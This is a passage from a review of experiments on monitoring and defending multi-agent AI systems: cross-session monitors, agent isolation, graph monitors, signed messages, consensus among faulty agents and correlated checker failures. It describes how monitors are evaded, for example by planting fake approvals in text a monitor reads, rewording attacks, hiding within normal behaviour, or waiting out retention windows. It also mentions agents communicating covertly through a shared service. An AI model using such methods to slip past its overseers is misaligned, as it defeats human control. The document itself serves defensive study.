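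Some testers attacked the monitor instead of the agents, by planting fake approvals in text it would read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Why a full log is not enough

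The clustering monitor selects a few records for its second model to read. Language models can now read very long texts, so a simpler plan would be to give one the whole log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with 26 scenarios, each containing a different type of attack spread over several sessions. The average scenario had about 24 sessions and four messages that carried part of the attack. Another 14 scenarios contained ordinary harmless work, and 14 more contained harmless work that resembled an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval.

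Three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the attacks. The first judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any session broke the agent's rules. The second read every message in time order. The third, the selective reader, kept a memory of up to 50 entries, ranked by how much they stood out, and gave the model only that memory.

Azarafrooz also made a harder version of the attacks. A stronger model reworded each session that the single-session judge had flagged, trying up to six times to get it past the judge. It had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses, so that a reader comparing sessions could still use them to link the sessions. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

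| Reader | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selective memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

#### Signal dilution

The full-log reader had all the single-session judge's evidence and much more, but it caught one fewer of the reworded attacks. The two also missed different attacks. In 12 scenarios, rewording had left no session that looked harmful alone, and the full-log reader caught five of these by connecting details across sessions. In six other scenarios, at least one session still looked harmful alone, and the single-session judge raised an alarm. The full-log reader received the same session among many harmless ones and raised no alarm.

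This effect, called signal dilution, occurs when so much harmless material surrounds the evidence that a reader who sees it no longer treats it as important. Even the longest log took up less than 15% of what the model could read at once, so lack of space was not the cause. A language model does not add up scores like the monitor in the bell-curve calculation, but it can also miss a weak pattern in a large amount of ordinary text.

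Suppose the firm copies the records of all ten agents into one file in time order. The question about unpaid bills might be on line 200, the change to the supplier's record on line 4,000 and the payment on line 9,000. Anyone can read all three lines, but would have no reason to connect them. If the firm sorts the file by supplier, the three lines are next to each other. Collecting the logs makes this possible, but somebody still has to choose what to sort by, and sorting by supplier would not reveal an attack that involves several suppliers and one stolen password.

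#### How far to trust the selective reader

These results are uncertain because they come from only 26 attack scenarios. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 54% to 86% for the selective reader and from 32% to 68% for the full-log reader, so they overlap. Comparing the readers scenario by scenario is more informative. The selective reader caught seven reworded attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two readers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

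The reason for the advantage is also unclear. The original attack scenarios contain 22 to 40 messages each, so if each memory entry is one message, a 50-entry memory never has to discard any. In that case, the improvement might come from merging similar messages, from putting the most unusual ones first, or from the instructions, which Azarafrooz adapted for the selective reader.

The selective reader also faced an easier test, because the rewording model had practised only against the single-session judge. An attacker who practised against the selective memory could try to make important messages look unremarkable. One attack that switched between identities escaped this way by accident, because after rewording, the messages that revealed the switch no longer ranked highly enough to be selected.

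The firm could instead run both the single-session judge and the full-log reader, and act on an alarm from either. Together they caught 19 of the reworded attacks, as many as the selective reader. But they would also raise false alarms on at least 9 of the 14 attack-like scenarios, compared with 3 for the selective reader.

The full-log reader ranks first on Azarafrooz's combined score for the reworded attacks, at 0.72 to 0.69. The score is also higher when the order of a reader's memory stays stable, because the model can then reuse earlier work and each check needs less computation. The full-log reader has no such memory and receives a perfect stability mark as a placeholder, so Azarafrooz advises against using the combined score to compare these two readers.

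Reading everything in one prompt also creates a danger, because some attacks in this benchmark consist of messages that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the monitor when they appear together in a log. Like the fake approvals that Brown and colleagues' testers planted, these attacks exploit the fact that a shared monitor has to read text written by attackers.

### How the experiments differ

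The four sets of results are hard to compare because the experiments make different assumptions:

| Study | Attacker | Harmless traffic | Does the attacker adapt? | Does the monitor know which requests belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues | A weak model that splits exam questions | 10 to 400 requests per user, with a varying harmful share | Yes, by adding harmless requests | Yes, by user |
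| Azarafrooz | Scripted attacks on an agent | About 20 harmless sessions around each attack, plus 28 harmless scenarios | Only against the single-session judge | Partly: it gets one scenario's sessions at a time |
| Brown and colleagues | A weak model that directs stronger agents | 10 or 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation | Not in the main test; six people did so separately | No, it relies on similarity |
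| Pramod and colleagues | A simulated user in one conversation | About as many harmless as harmful transcripts | Not in the main test | Yes, by conversation |

A wider view helped in all four, but it helped some monitors only slightly. When the monitor had information about which requests belonged together, the benefit was sometimes large. For example, memory raised Llama 3 70B's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Without that information, and with 100 times more harmless traffic than attacks, the clustering monitor's detection rate was about 11 percentage points higher than the ordinary monitor's at the same false-positive rate.

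This does not prove that linkage caused the difference, because the tasks, models and measures differ too. Testing this would require giving one monitor the same traffic with and without account information. Sun and colleagues ran such a test with their privileged policy, which worked well only when it knew who pooled the answers. But their harmless requests closely matched the attacker's, whereas most of the harmless traffic in Brown and colleagues' test came from people and agents doing other kinds of work.

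None of the four main tests combines unlinked accounts, a large volume of harmless traffic and an attacker who adapts to the monitor. The two-month exercise by Brown and colleagues comes closest, but it was meant to find and repair weaknesses. Its catch rates reflect the attacks that six testers happened to try, and another team might have concentrated on the attacks that worked best.

### What simulated traffic leaves out

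Attacks are probably much rarer on a live service than in these tests, so false alarms would far outnumber them. At the false-positive rate of 1.47% in Brown and colleagues' test, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. It would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the tests do not establish how many attacks the monitor would still catch at that threshold.

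The harmless traffic is also less ambiguous than real traffic. Brown and colleagues drew it from collections of coding and web tasks, which probably include few security professionals testing their own employers' systems. These professionals make the same requests as attackers, and the instructions to the second model warn that its policy may block legitimate defensive work. A simulation of ordinary programming can show that the monitor rarely interferes with ordinary programmers, but it provides little evidence of how often the monitor would stop a hospital's security team from checking for a newly published flaw.

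Real users also influence one another. When a popular program has a security flaw, thousands of people may ask about it on the same afternoon, and their requests would form a dense cluster that looks suspicious. False alarms would then come in bursts, when staff are least able to deal with them. Researchers who sample harmless conversations at random from old collections spread such events out or omit them.

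A live monitor also needs a limit on how long it keeps evidence of suspicious activity. Over months, harmless requests accumulate and fill its clusters with misleading evidence, as the testers found on a smaller scale. But if the monitor deletes evidence after a week, an attacker can wait that long before continuing. The simulated streams test how a monitor sorts a fixed collection of conversations, but not whether its stored evidence stays useful as customers, software and attackers change.

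Finally, researchers plant every attack in an experiment themselves, so they can count the ones a monitor misses. The operator of a live service knows only about the attacks that it or somebody else has found. It can plant test attacks and count how many its monitor catches, but these cover only the methods its staff have thought of. If alarms suddenly fall, the alarm count alone cannot show whether attackers have left or have learned to avoid the monitor.

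## Experiments on compromise passing between agents

A connection that carries evidence between agents can also carry an attack. Agents that share a job read one another's output and act on it, so an attacker who controls one of them may be able to mislead the rest. The main argument for isolating agents is that connecting them creates this risk.

### Where compromise crosses

Yang and colleagues trace each attack from the point where the attacker's influence enters a system to the harm it causes. In the ten-agent firm, that influence could pass from one agent to another in four ways.

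Compromise can pass between agents most directly through messages. If a mail agent has obeyed instructions hidden in an email, it can repeat them in its own words, and a coding agent may treat them as a legitimate request from another agent. Shared memory also carries influence over time, because a false note that one agent writes today may mislead another next week, after the firm has cleaned the first agent. Tools can connect agents that never exchange messages, for example when one agent saves a file that another opens and runs. Delegated authority matters most when the attacker has compromised an agent with few powers of its own. For example, a mail agent that can't pay anyone may be able to ask an invoice agent to do so.

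One attack can use several of these crossings. In Yang and colleagues' main example, outside content enters the system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each step may look valid to the agent that takes it. The violation is clear only to someone who knows where the instruction came from and what its original sender was allowed to request.

Even after the spread stops, copies of the attacker's text may survive in memories and files, and agents may still hold permissions they received from the compromised agent. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

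### Would a single agent have failed too?

An attack that succeeds against a team of agents might also succeed against a single agent doing the whole job, so Yang and colleagues ask researchers to repeat the attack without interaction between agents. Suppose a malicious email leads to a fraudulent payment in 30% of runs with ten agents. If a single agent with all ten jobs also pays in 30% of runs, the team has inherited the single agent's weakness. If the single agent pays in 5% of runs, interaction has amplified the weakness, and if it never pays, combining the agents has created it. Some harms, such as secret collusion, cannot occur with one agent, so to study them researchers have to keep the agents and change the link between them.

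Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found that few include such comparisons. Of the 21 that tested attacks with a single-agent counterpart, only six ran the single-agent version. Of the 36 that tested something without such a counterpart, 12 varied the relation they were studying. Some evaluations tested both. Forty-two of the 44 kept the system's membership fixed, so they provide little evidence about systems where unfamiliar agents join and leave.

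Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that a system's safety can fall to that of its weakest agent. Strong models that summarised other agents' work repeated a corrupted sub-agent's error in 751 of 757 trials. Their other tests show why it matters to compare teams with a single agent. In one set-up, a strong model gave the attacker's answer in all 180 runs when it relied on a weaker assistant, but also in 172 of 180 runs when it worked alone, so the team made little difference. In another, the strong model never erred alone, but erred in 44 of 180 runs with the weaker assistant and in one of 180 with an assistant as capable as itself, so the harm came from relying on a weaker agent.

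### Three isolation measures and their costs

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, review ways to limit what passes between agents. They describe each connection by a contract

Γ = (T, A, C, S),

which limits how far the receiver may trust what arrives (T), what authority it carries (A), which capabilities it can use (C), and which stored information it can affect (S). A message breaks isolation only if it exceeds one of these limits. In the firm, an email from a supplier may state the amount of an invoice, but it exceeds its authority if it also changes the firm's rule for approving payments.

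Jing and colleagues conclude that separate privileges and divided memory may be more durable defences than general prompt filtering. Their review compares designs but gives no figures for how much these defences reduce usefulness. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave the same browser, coding and desktop tasks to a single agent and to teams with different designs, and measured success on both harmful and harmless tasks. Because the attacker was a malicious user rather than an intruder who had captured one of the agents, the tests are more direct evidence of how much isolation reduces usefulness than of how well it limits spread.

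#### Separate permissions

If the mail agent's credentials give access only to the mailbox, an intruder who captures that agent doesn't directly gain access to the payment system. The intruder can still send requests to the invoice agent, so that agent needs its own rule about whose requests it will carry out.

Hagag and colleagues divided a browser's functions among two, three or four specialist agents, each with its own tools, under a coordinating agent. With GPT-4o, the specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for a single agent. In coding, the same kind of division lowered the success rate on harmless tasks from 58% to between 38% and 48%. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on whether the work divides easily.

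The specialists also completed 27% to 38% of harmful browser tasks, while the single agent completed 10%. This is probably because each specialist saw only a small instruction, such as to click a button, and had little chance to recognise the purpose, as in a split attack. The tests changed roles and instructions along with permissions, so narrow permissions alone may not explain the result. GPT-5.4, which has stronger safety training, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. For a weaker model, permissions that contain an intruder may also make it harder to recognise a malicious customer.

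#### Partitioned memory

A firm can give each agent a private memory, or sort information into levels and let each agent read only the levels it needs. *AgentSafe* (2025) tests the second approach on groups of four to ten agents. In a ring of nine, its attack score (lower is better) was 46 with the defence and 78 without it. The gap widened with group size, as one would expect if the partitions stop the attacker's influence from accumulating.

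Hagag and colleagues' tests suggest that private memory can lead agents to complete fewer harmless tasks. Four browser agents working as equals completed 34 of 42 harmless tasks when each had a private memory, and 41 when every agent could see the others' full history. The share of harmful tasks they completed hardly changed, at 7% with private memory and 8% with shared memory.

The results were different in coding. Under a coordinating agent, teams with private memory completed more harmless tasks than teams with shared memory (48% compared with 38%) and fewer harmful ones (17.5% compared with 23.8%). When the agents were equals, shared memory was better on both measures. Across six combinations of task and team structure, Hagag and colleagues found that more visibility consistently reduced harm in one, increased it in two and had no clear effect in three. These differences often amount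 to only a few tasks, so they are a weak guide to any particular firm, but they are evidence against the assumption that agents become safer when they can see everything the other agents are doing.

#### Restricted channels

A restricted channel accepts only certain kinds of message. The mail agent might be able to send the invoice agent a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, but no free text. This leaves little room for hidden instructions, though a compromised agent can still send a false amount.

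Wang and Mannby's results show how a restriction can also harm the receiver. In one set-up, a strong model read a file itself in 180 runs and noticed a sign that the file was false every time. When a weaker assistant read the file and wrote a report, the report mentioned the sign in only 96 runs. The models behind the figure of 751 in 757 had only such reports, so they failed at least partly because they lacked evidence. When the researchers also gave these models the source record, the models made no errors in 780 trials, although the assistants were still corrupted.

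The invoice agent should therefore receive few instructions from other agents but be able to read the original invoice and the supplier's earlier bank details directly. This takes more time and computing, and the firm must keep the originals where the mail agent can't alter them.

### How the pattern of connections affects spread

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits NetSafe (Yu and colleagues, 2024) with first identifying how misinformation and bias spread differently through different networks of agents. The G-Safeguard experiments included chains, where each agent passes its work to the next; trees, where messages pass through branches; stars, which have one agent at the centre; and random networks. The researchers told some agents to spread wrong answers to common-sense questions, then let all the agents talk for three rounds.

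The table gives the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly. This measure includes honest mistakes, so about a quarter or a third of the agents count as failures before any conversation. The columns marked "monitored" show the effect of a defence that reads the network.

| Pattern | DeepSeek-V3 at the start | DeepSeek-V3 after three rounds | DeepSeek-V3, monitored | Llama 3.1 70B at the start | Llama 3.1 70B after three rounds | Llama 3.1 70B, monitored |
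|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 24% | 55% | 31% | 27% | 52% | 35% |
| Tree | 25% | 63% | 29% | 34% | 56% | 39% |
| Star | 25% | 74% | 29% | 32% | 56% | 34% |
| Random | 24% | 76% | 32% | 26% | 54% | 37% |

With DeepSeek-V3, the errors spread much further through a star or a random network than along a chain, but with Llama, the network's shape made almost no difference. A firm therefore cannot assume that a chain will contain an attack just because it has fewer links.

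The best pattern also depends on the threat. When Hagag and colleagues tested requests from a malicious user, GPT-4o agents completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Four specialists in a star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists, all connected | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

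The fully connected team did best on browser tasks, probably because every agent saw the whole goal and could refuse it. In the coding chain, the harmful request reached later agents as an ordinary specification from another agent, and few teams refused at the planning stage. The desktop figures come from only 44 tasks, so a difference of five percentage points is about two tasks.

These attacks can also reach their targets in applications people use. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports attacks that travelled from agent to agent in an eight-agent research assistant and a twelve-agent trading system. They succeeded in 17 of 20 runs and took about four rounds on average. A monitor that checks the network between rounds would have several chances to interrupt an attack of that length.

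### Monitors that read the network

The defence in Wang and colleagues' experiments, G-Safeguard, treats the system as a graph in which agents are nodes and messages are the links between them. After each round of conversation, it converts every agent's text and every exchange into a list of numbers. A neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages, and repeats this several times, so that the result also reflects what happened several links away. From the final numbers hᵢ it calculates the probability that agent i is under attack:

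pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ)),

where f is a scoring function learned from labelled examples and σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. If the probability is high, the system cuts that agent's outgoing links before the next round. The suspect can still listen, but its colleagues no longer read its messages.

In the tests above, this brought errors back near their starting level. A monitor trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups without retraining. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of failed agents after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

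The monitor did less well against attacks that arrived through tools. In six of 20 combinations of model and network, more agents failed with the monitor than without it, including in all four networks of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents. In another test, the monitor's accuracy in identifying attackers was mostly above 75%. At 75% accuracy, one judgement in four is wrong, and mistaking a healthy agent for an attacker removes useful work from the conversation.

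Other researchers have since repeated parts of this work. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for G-Safeguard on several networks and kinds of attack. The paper's own monitor, which needs no labelled attacks for training, stayed above 0.90. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted G-Safeguard to agents that make recommendations and found that it reduced contamination in every case compared with no defence. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers supplied the attackers in every test. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the main evaluations of graph monitors focus on attacks rather than ordinary faults, such as an agent working from outdated information. A firm would need to know how often such faults lead the monitor to disconnect an honest agent.

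Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard cannot prevent the first compromise, because it needs a round of messages before it can detect anything. Yang and colleagues describe a newer system, *SAIGuard* (2026), which predicts how a message would change its receiver and can block it before delivery. This could prevent the first compromise, but each message has to wait for the prediction.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) extends the search beyond single agents and links to whole paths through the system. The firm could use this to look for any path where an outside email changes a supplier's bank details and then triggers a payment. Each link on that path might be normal, even though the complete path almost never occurs in honest work.

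### What a signed message proves

A compromised agent may also pretend to be another agent, or alter a message it passes on. Signatures address both problems. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact message, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the message on the way.

The signature proves that someone with the secret key approved this text, but not that the text is true or that the sender is still under its owner's control. Once an intruder controls the mail agent, the agent will sign the intruder's requests with its genuine key, and the invoice agent will find every signature valid.

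Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine signatures with permissions that expire when a task ends. They also consider zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that a message obeys a declared rule without revealing the message's contents. They point out that a malicious result can still pass this check. If the rule permits payments below $10,000 to registered suppliers, a fraudulent $9,000 payment to a registered supplier satisfies it.

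Signatures are still useful after a compromise. If the firm learns that an intruder controlled the mail agent from noon, it can find everything the agent signed after that time and check how other agents responded. It can also revoke the agent's key, although other agents may accept the key until they receive notice of the revocation.

Ordinary signatures add little overhead and can take as little as 64 bytes. Budzyn and colleagues recommend preparing for quantum computers, which could break the usual methods. One family of replacement signatures takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes each, so five of them would add at least 12 kilobytes to a message. Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than checking one, and may cause unacceptable delays. Their complete architecture exists only as a specification, and they expect practical problems in building it.

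### Traces from purpose to action

An agent's actions are a better guide than its signature to whether it is still doing its job. Budzyn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record. Application records contain prompts, messages between agents and requests to use tools, while system records list the programs that start, the files they open and the network connections they make.

Suppose the invoice agent writes that it will check the total on an invoice, but its sandbox then opens the customer list and contacts an unfamiliar server. The application record looks ordinary. The system record shows the unusual activity but not whether an employee asked for it. An end-to-end trace connects the two records and exposes the mismatch between the agent's stated purpose and its actions.

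Budzyn and colleagues describe AgentSight, a tool that connects an agent's traffic with its language model to the actions that follow. It observes both by running small, verified programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. Because the tool doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, the agent can't hide an action simply by leaving it out. Such tools still have to scale to large systems spread over many machines.

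A split attack may leave no mismatch between what any single agent said it would do and what it did, so finding the attack requires a trace that continues from one agent to the next. Yang and colleagues recommend a graph that starts with the first event an attacker influenced and records how data, instructions and authority passed from there to the final harm. Of the 20 evaluations that collected full execution traces, only one reported such a graph. The others could show that a false message came before a payment, but not whether the payment depended on it.

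Even a complete graph doesn't prove causation. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the events with one element removed. For example, the firm could rerun the day's work in a sandbox without the suspicious email and see whether the agents still try to make the payment. One replay is not enough, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. When Wang and Mannby repeated their trials, the two results for the same question disagreed 13% of the time.

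### Narrow work channels and one-way records

The experiments support treating work channels and monitoring records differently. Agents need enough information to do their jobs, but giving them the other agents' full history reduced harm in only one of the six combinations Hagag and colleagues tested. Graph monitors benefited from seeing the whole conversation, and this didn't require showing it to any agent. The firm can therefore keep the channels between its agents narrow and still collect records from all ten.

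A collector outside the sandboxes copies each message and action to a separate store. Records flow only into the store, and the agents have no permission to read it or write to it. An intruder who controls the mail agent then can't erase the evidence, use the store to pass messages to the coding agent, or learn which actions raised suspicion. The firm must also check that the agents can't communicate through another shared service, as OpenAI's agents did in a 2026 incident.

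The monitor needs a way to act on what it finds, but it doesn't need to send free text to the agents. It could have a few fixed commands, such as holding a payment, suspending a password or cutting a link. The attacker's text could still trick a monitor limited to these commands into missing the attack or stopping legitimate work, but the monitor couldn't order a payment or pass the attacker's instructions to another agent.

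## Experiments on components that check one another

A monitor that can hold a payment is a target, because an attacker who deceives it or takes it over can get the payment through. The firm with ten agents could respond with mutual checking, in which one component verifies, votes on or can stop the work of another. How much this helps depends on which components can stop which others and how often two components make the same mistake.

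### Four ways to check another component

After the invoice agent prepares a payment, a second model can compare it with the original invoice and the supplier's earlier bank details. The payment system sends the money only if this reviewer approves. The reviewer should decide before reading the invoice agent's reasons, because an intruder may have written them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives similar advice about human reviewers, who tend to adopt a machine's assumptions after reading its answer.

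Several components can also examine the same payment and vote. In many designs, one agent leads the group. Jo (2025) points out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that several malicious leaders in a row slow such a group down, because each one forces a new round in which the models must answer again. In Jo's alternative, worker agents answer at the same time, and separate evaluator agents score and rank the answers.

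One component can check whether another still behaves as expected. It might compare the mail agent's tool use with its tool use in earlier weeks, or send the agent test emails for which the firm knows the right response. These checks can reveal a takeover that isn't visible in any single message. But an intruder who stays within the agent's usual behavior will escape notice, and a legitimate change in the work may cause a false alarm.

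Finally, an ordinary program can enforce a fixed rule whatever the models conclude. For example, it can refuse any payment to a bank account that changed within the last day. Ghanem notes that such programs don't share a language model's blind spots. But they catch only what somebody wrote them to catch, so a fraudster who waits two days gets past this rule.

| Form of checking | Who can stop whom | What an intruder who controls the checker can do |
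|---|---|---|
| Review before action | The reviewer can stop the agent, but not the reverse | Approve a bad payment that the agent proposes, or block every payment, but not start one |
| Majority vote of three | Any two members can overrule the other | Decide the result when the other two disagree; an intruder in the program that counts the votes decides every result |
| Watching behaviour | The watcher can suspend the agent it watches | Hide a takeover, or suspend a healthy agent |
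| Fixed rule | The rule stops every agent, and only staff with access to it can lift it | Edit the rule, or the records it relies on, without having to deceive any model |

A reviewer that can only block makes theft harder, because the thief must defeat both the agent and the reviewer, but it also makes disruption easier, because an intruder in either one can stop the work. If two agents can suspend each other, an intruder who controls one can suspend the other. Ghanem therefore argues for a way to halt the system from outside, since an attacker who can defeat the underlying model may have defeated every check that runs on it.

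### How many liars a group can tolerate

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may do anything at all, including telling different colleagues different things. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the classical result for a network in which every component can reach every other and messages arrive reliably and on time. A method that guarantees agreement among n components, of which f are Byzantine, exists if and only if

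n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four components can therefore tolerate one liar, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

Three components that exchange unsigned messages cannot tolerate one liar. Suppose the mail, records and invoice agents must agree on whether to pay a bill. The mail agent tells the records agent to pay and tells the invoice agent not to. The records agent then tells the invoice agent that the mail agent said "pay". Either the mail agent or the records agent is lying, and the invoice agent can't tell which. A fourth agent could supply another report of what the mail agent said. Signatures would also help, because the records agent could forward the mail agent's signed message.

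A rough count gives the same bound for larger groups. If three of ten components may be compromised, an honest one can count on only seven replies, including its own, because the compromised three may never answer. But the three that don't answer could instead be honest and slow, so three of the seven replies may be false, which leaves a majority of four honest ones. With nine components, an honest one could count on only six replies, and three of those could be false, so the honest replies might not be a majority.

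The bound covers whether honest components can agree, not whether what they agree on is true. Ten honest agents that all read the same forged invoice can agree to pay it. The bound also assumes that no more than f components are compromised, and adding components doesn't ensure this. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of compromising any given component. If the ten components are compromised independently, the chance that four or more are compromised is about 1.3%. If all ten run the same model, and the attack works on either all of them or none, that chance is 10%, the same as for a single component, and the ten matching votes would look like strong confirmation.

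Real agents probably lie between these extremes, because copies of one model can have different instructions and see different data. The firm would have to measure how much these differences reduce the correlation between their failures.

### Groups of language models with faulty members

The classical result assumes that honest components follow a fixed procedure exactly, which language models often fail to do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. A run succeeded if the honest agents all ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

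Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of sixteen. A warning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. A single faulty agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. In the firm, a compromised agent that can't get a fraud approved might still block honest payments. The faulty agents were weaker than true Byzantine components because they had to send the same message to everyone.

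Anand and Pappas tried to repair such groups with a fixed rule. They used fifteen honest agents running a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and added faulty agents that pushed the group towards high or low numbers. Fifteen honest agents can tolerate seven faulty ones under the classical bound, but with two or four faulty agents the groups reached agreement in only 17 of 60 runs.

An ordinary program applies the rule, removing the f highest and f lowest proposals before an agent sees them. If the proposals are 1, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 and 49, and f is 1, the agent sees only 22 to 26. With this filter, the groups agreed in 59 of 60 runs. The filter also worked when the researchers set f to six but four or fewer agents were faulty, which is useful because a defender seldom knows exactly how many agents are faulty.

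The test favoured the filter because the faulty agents proposed extreme values and had no information about it. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposes numbers within the honest range could evade it. The filter also needs answers that can be ranked, such as invoice amounts, so it can't be used for a decision about whether to trust a supplier.

Honest mistakes also reduce the number of attackers a group can tolerate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it follows the procedure but gives wrong answers through limited ability, because the other agents can't distinguish this from sabotage. If a group can tolerate three Byzantine members and two have made honest mistakes, it can tolerate only one attacker.

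### How often separate programs fail together

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the set-up. Programmers worked from the same specification, without communicating, to write programs that decided from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. A small number of mistakes, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

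To decide whether joint failures are more common than chance, the researchers needed to know how many to expect. If program i fails on a proportion pᵢ of inputs and the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Let P₁ be the probability that exactly one program fails. In T tests, the expected number of inputs on which two or more programs fail is T(1 − P₀ − P₁).

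Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screen. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. The improvement was this large in large part because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

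The remaining failures come largely from a shared mistake. Eighteen of the programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and many of them failed on the same inputs. No group of three failed more than 419 times. If the eighteen programs all shared those 419 failures, the groups containing at least two of them would be enough to produce the observed average of 131. Voting thus appears to have removed errors made by a single program but not those shared by many. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

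Programs written in different languages still often failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared the improvement from a majority vote with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using different languages helped less than using different models, and using different prompts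 made very little difference. Giving ten copies of one model different instructions may therefore do little to stop them from making the same mistakes.

The programs' failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, and an attacker can choose such inputs. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that failures on different inputs often came from the same mistake.

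Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar limit outside programming. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was better than an average model but worse than the best one. The other two studies have the same pattern:

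| Study | Measure | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | Failures in a million tests | 387 | 131 (three programs) | 0 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Reliability, out of 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 (five programs) | 0.98 |
| Manrique and colleagues | Accuracy, out of 1 | 0.75 | 0.843 (15 models) | 0.905 |

The votes also lose to the best member because weaker members can outvote it. In the legal test, for example, the weakest models answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly, and their votes counted as much as the strongest model's. A firm that knows which checker is best may do better to use it alone. But none of these tests included an attacker. A vote also protects against the capture of one member, whereas an intruder who takes over a firm's only checker gets past it every time.

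Goel and colleagues (2025), whose results Ghanem reports, measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, adjusting for chance agreement. They found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A firm that upgrades both its invoice agent and its reviewer could therefore get two better models that are worse at catching each other's errors. This pattern was found across many models, and a particular pair may not follow it.

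### Seven safeguards around one language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven safeguards fail under attack when placed around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. One was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. Two were probes, small classifiers that use the protected model's internal activity as input. Two were filters that checked for unnatural text. The sixth added a safety reminder to the model's instructions. The seventh ran the model on several altered copies of each request and returned an answer of the kind most copies produced.

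An automated attacker then looked for ways to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. It knew which safeguard it faced, and the researchers repeated each search three times.

Two safeguards can overlap in three senses. They may be vulnerable on the same harmful requests, though each to a different wording. They may both miss the same wording. Or they may be parts of one system that an attacker tries to defeat as a whole. Safeguards that fail on the same requests but never on the same wording overlap completely in the first sense and not at all in the second, so Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three.

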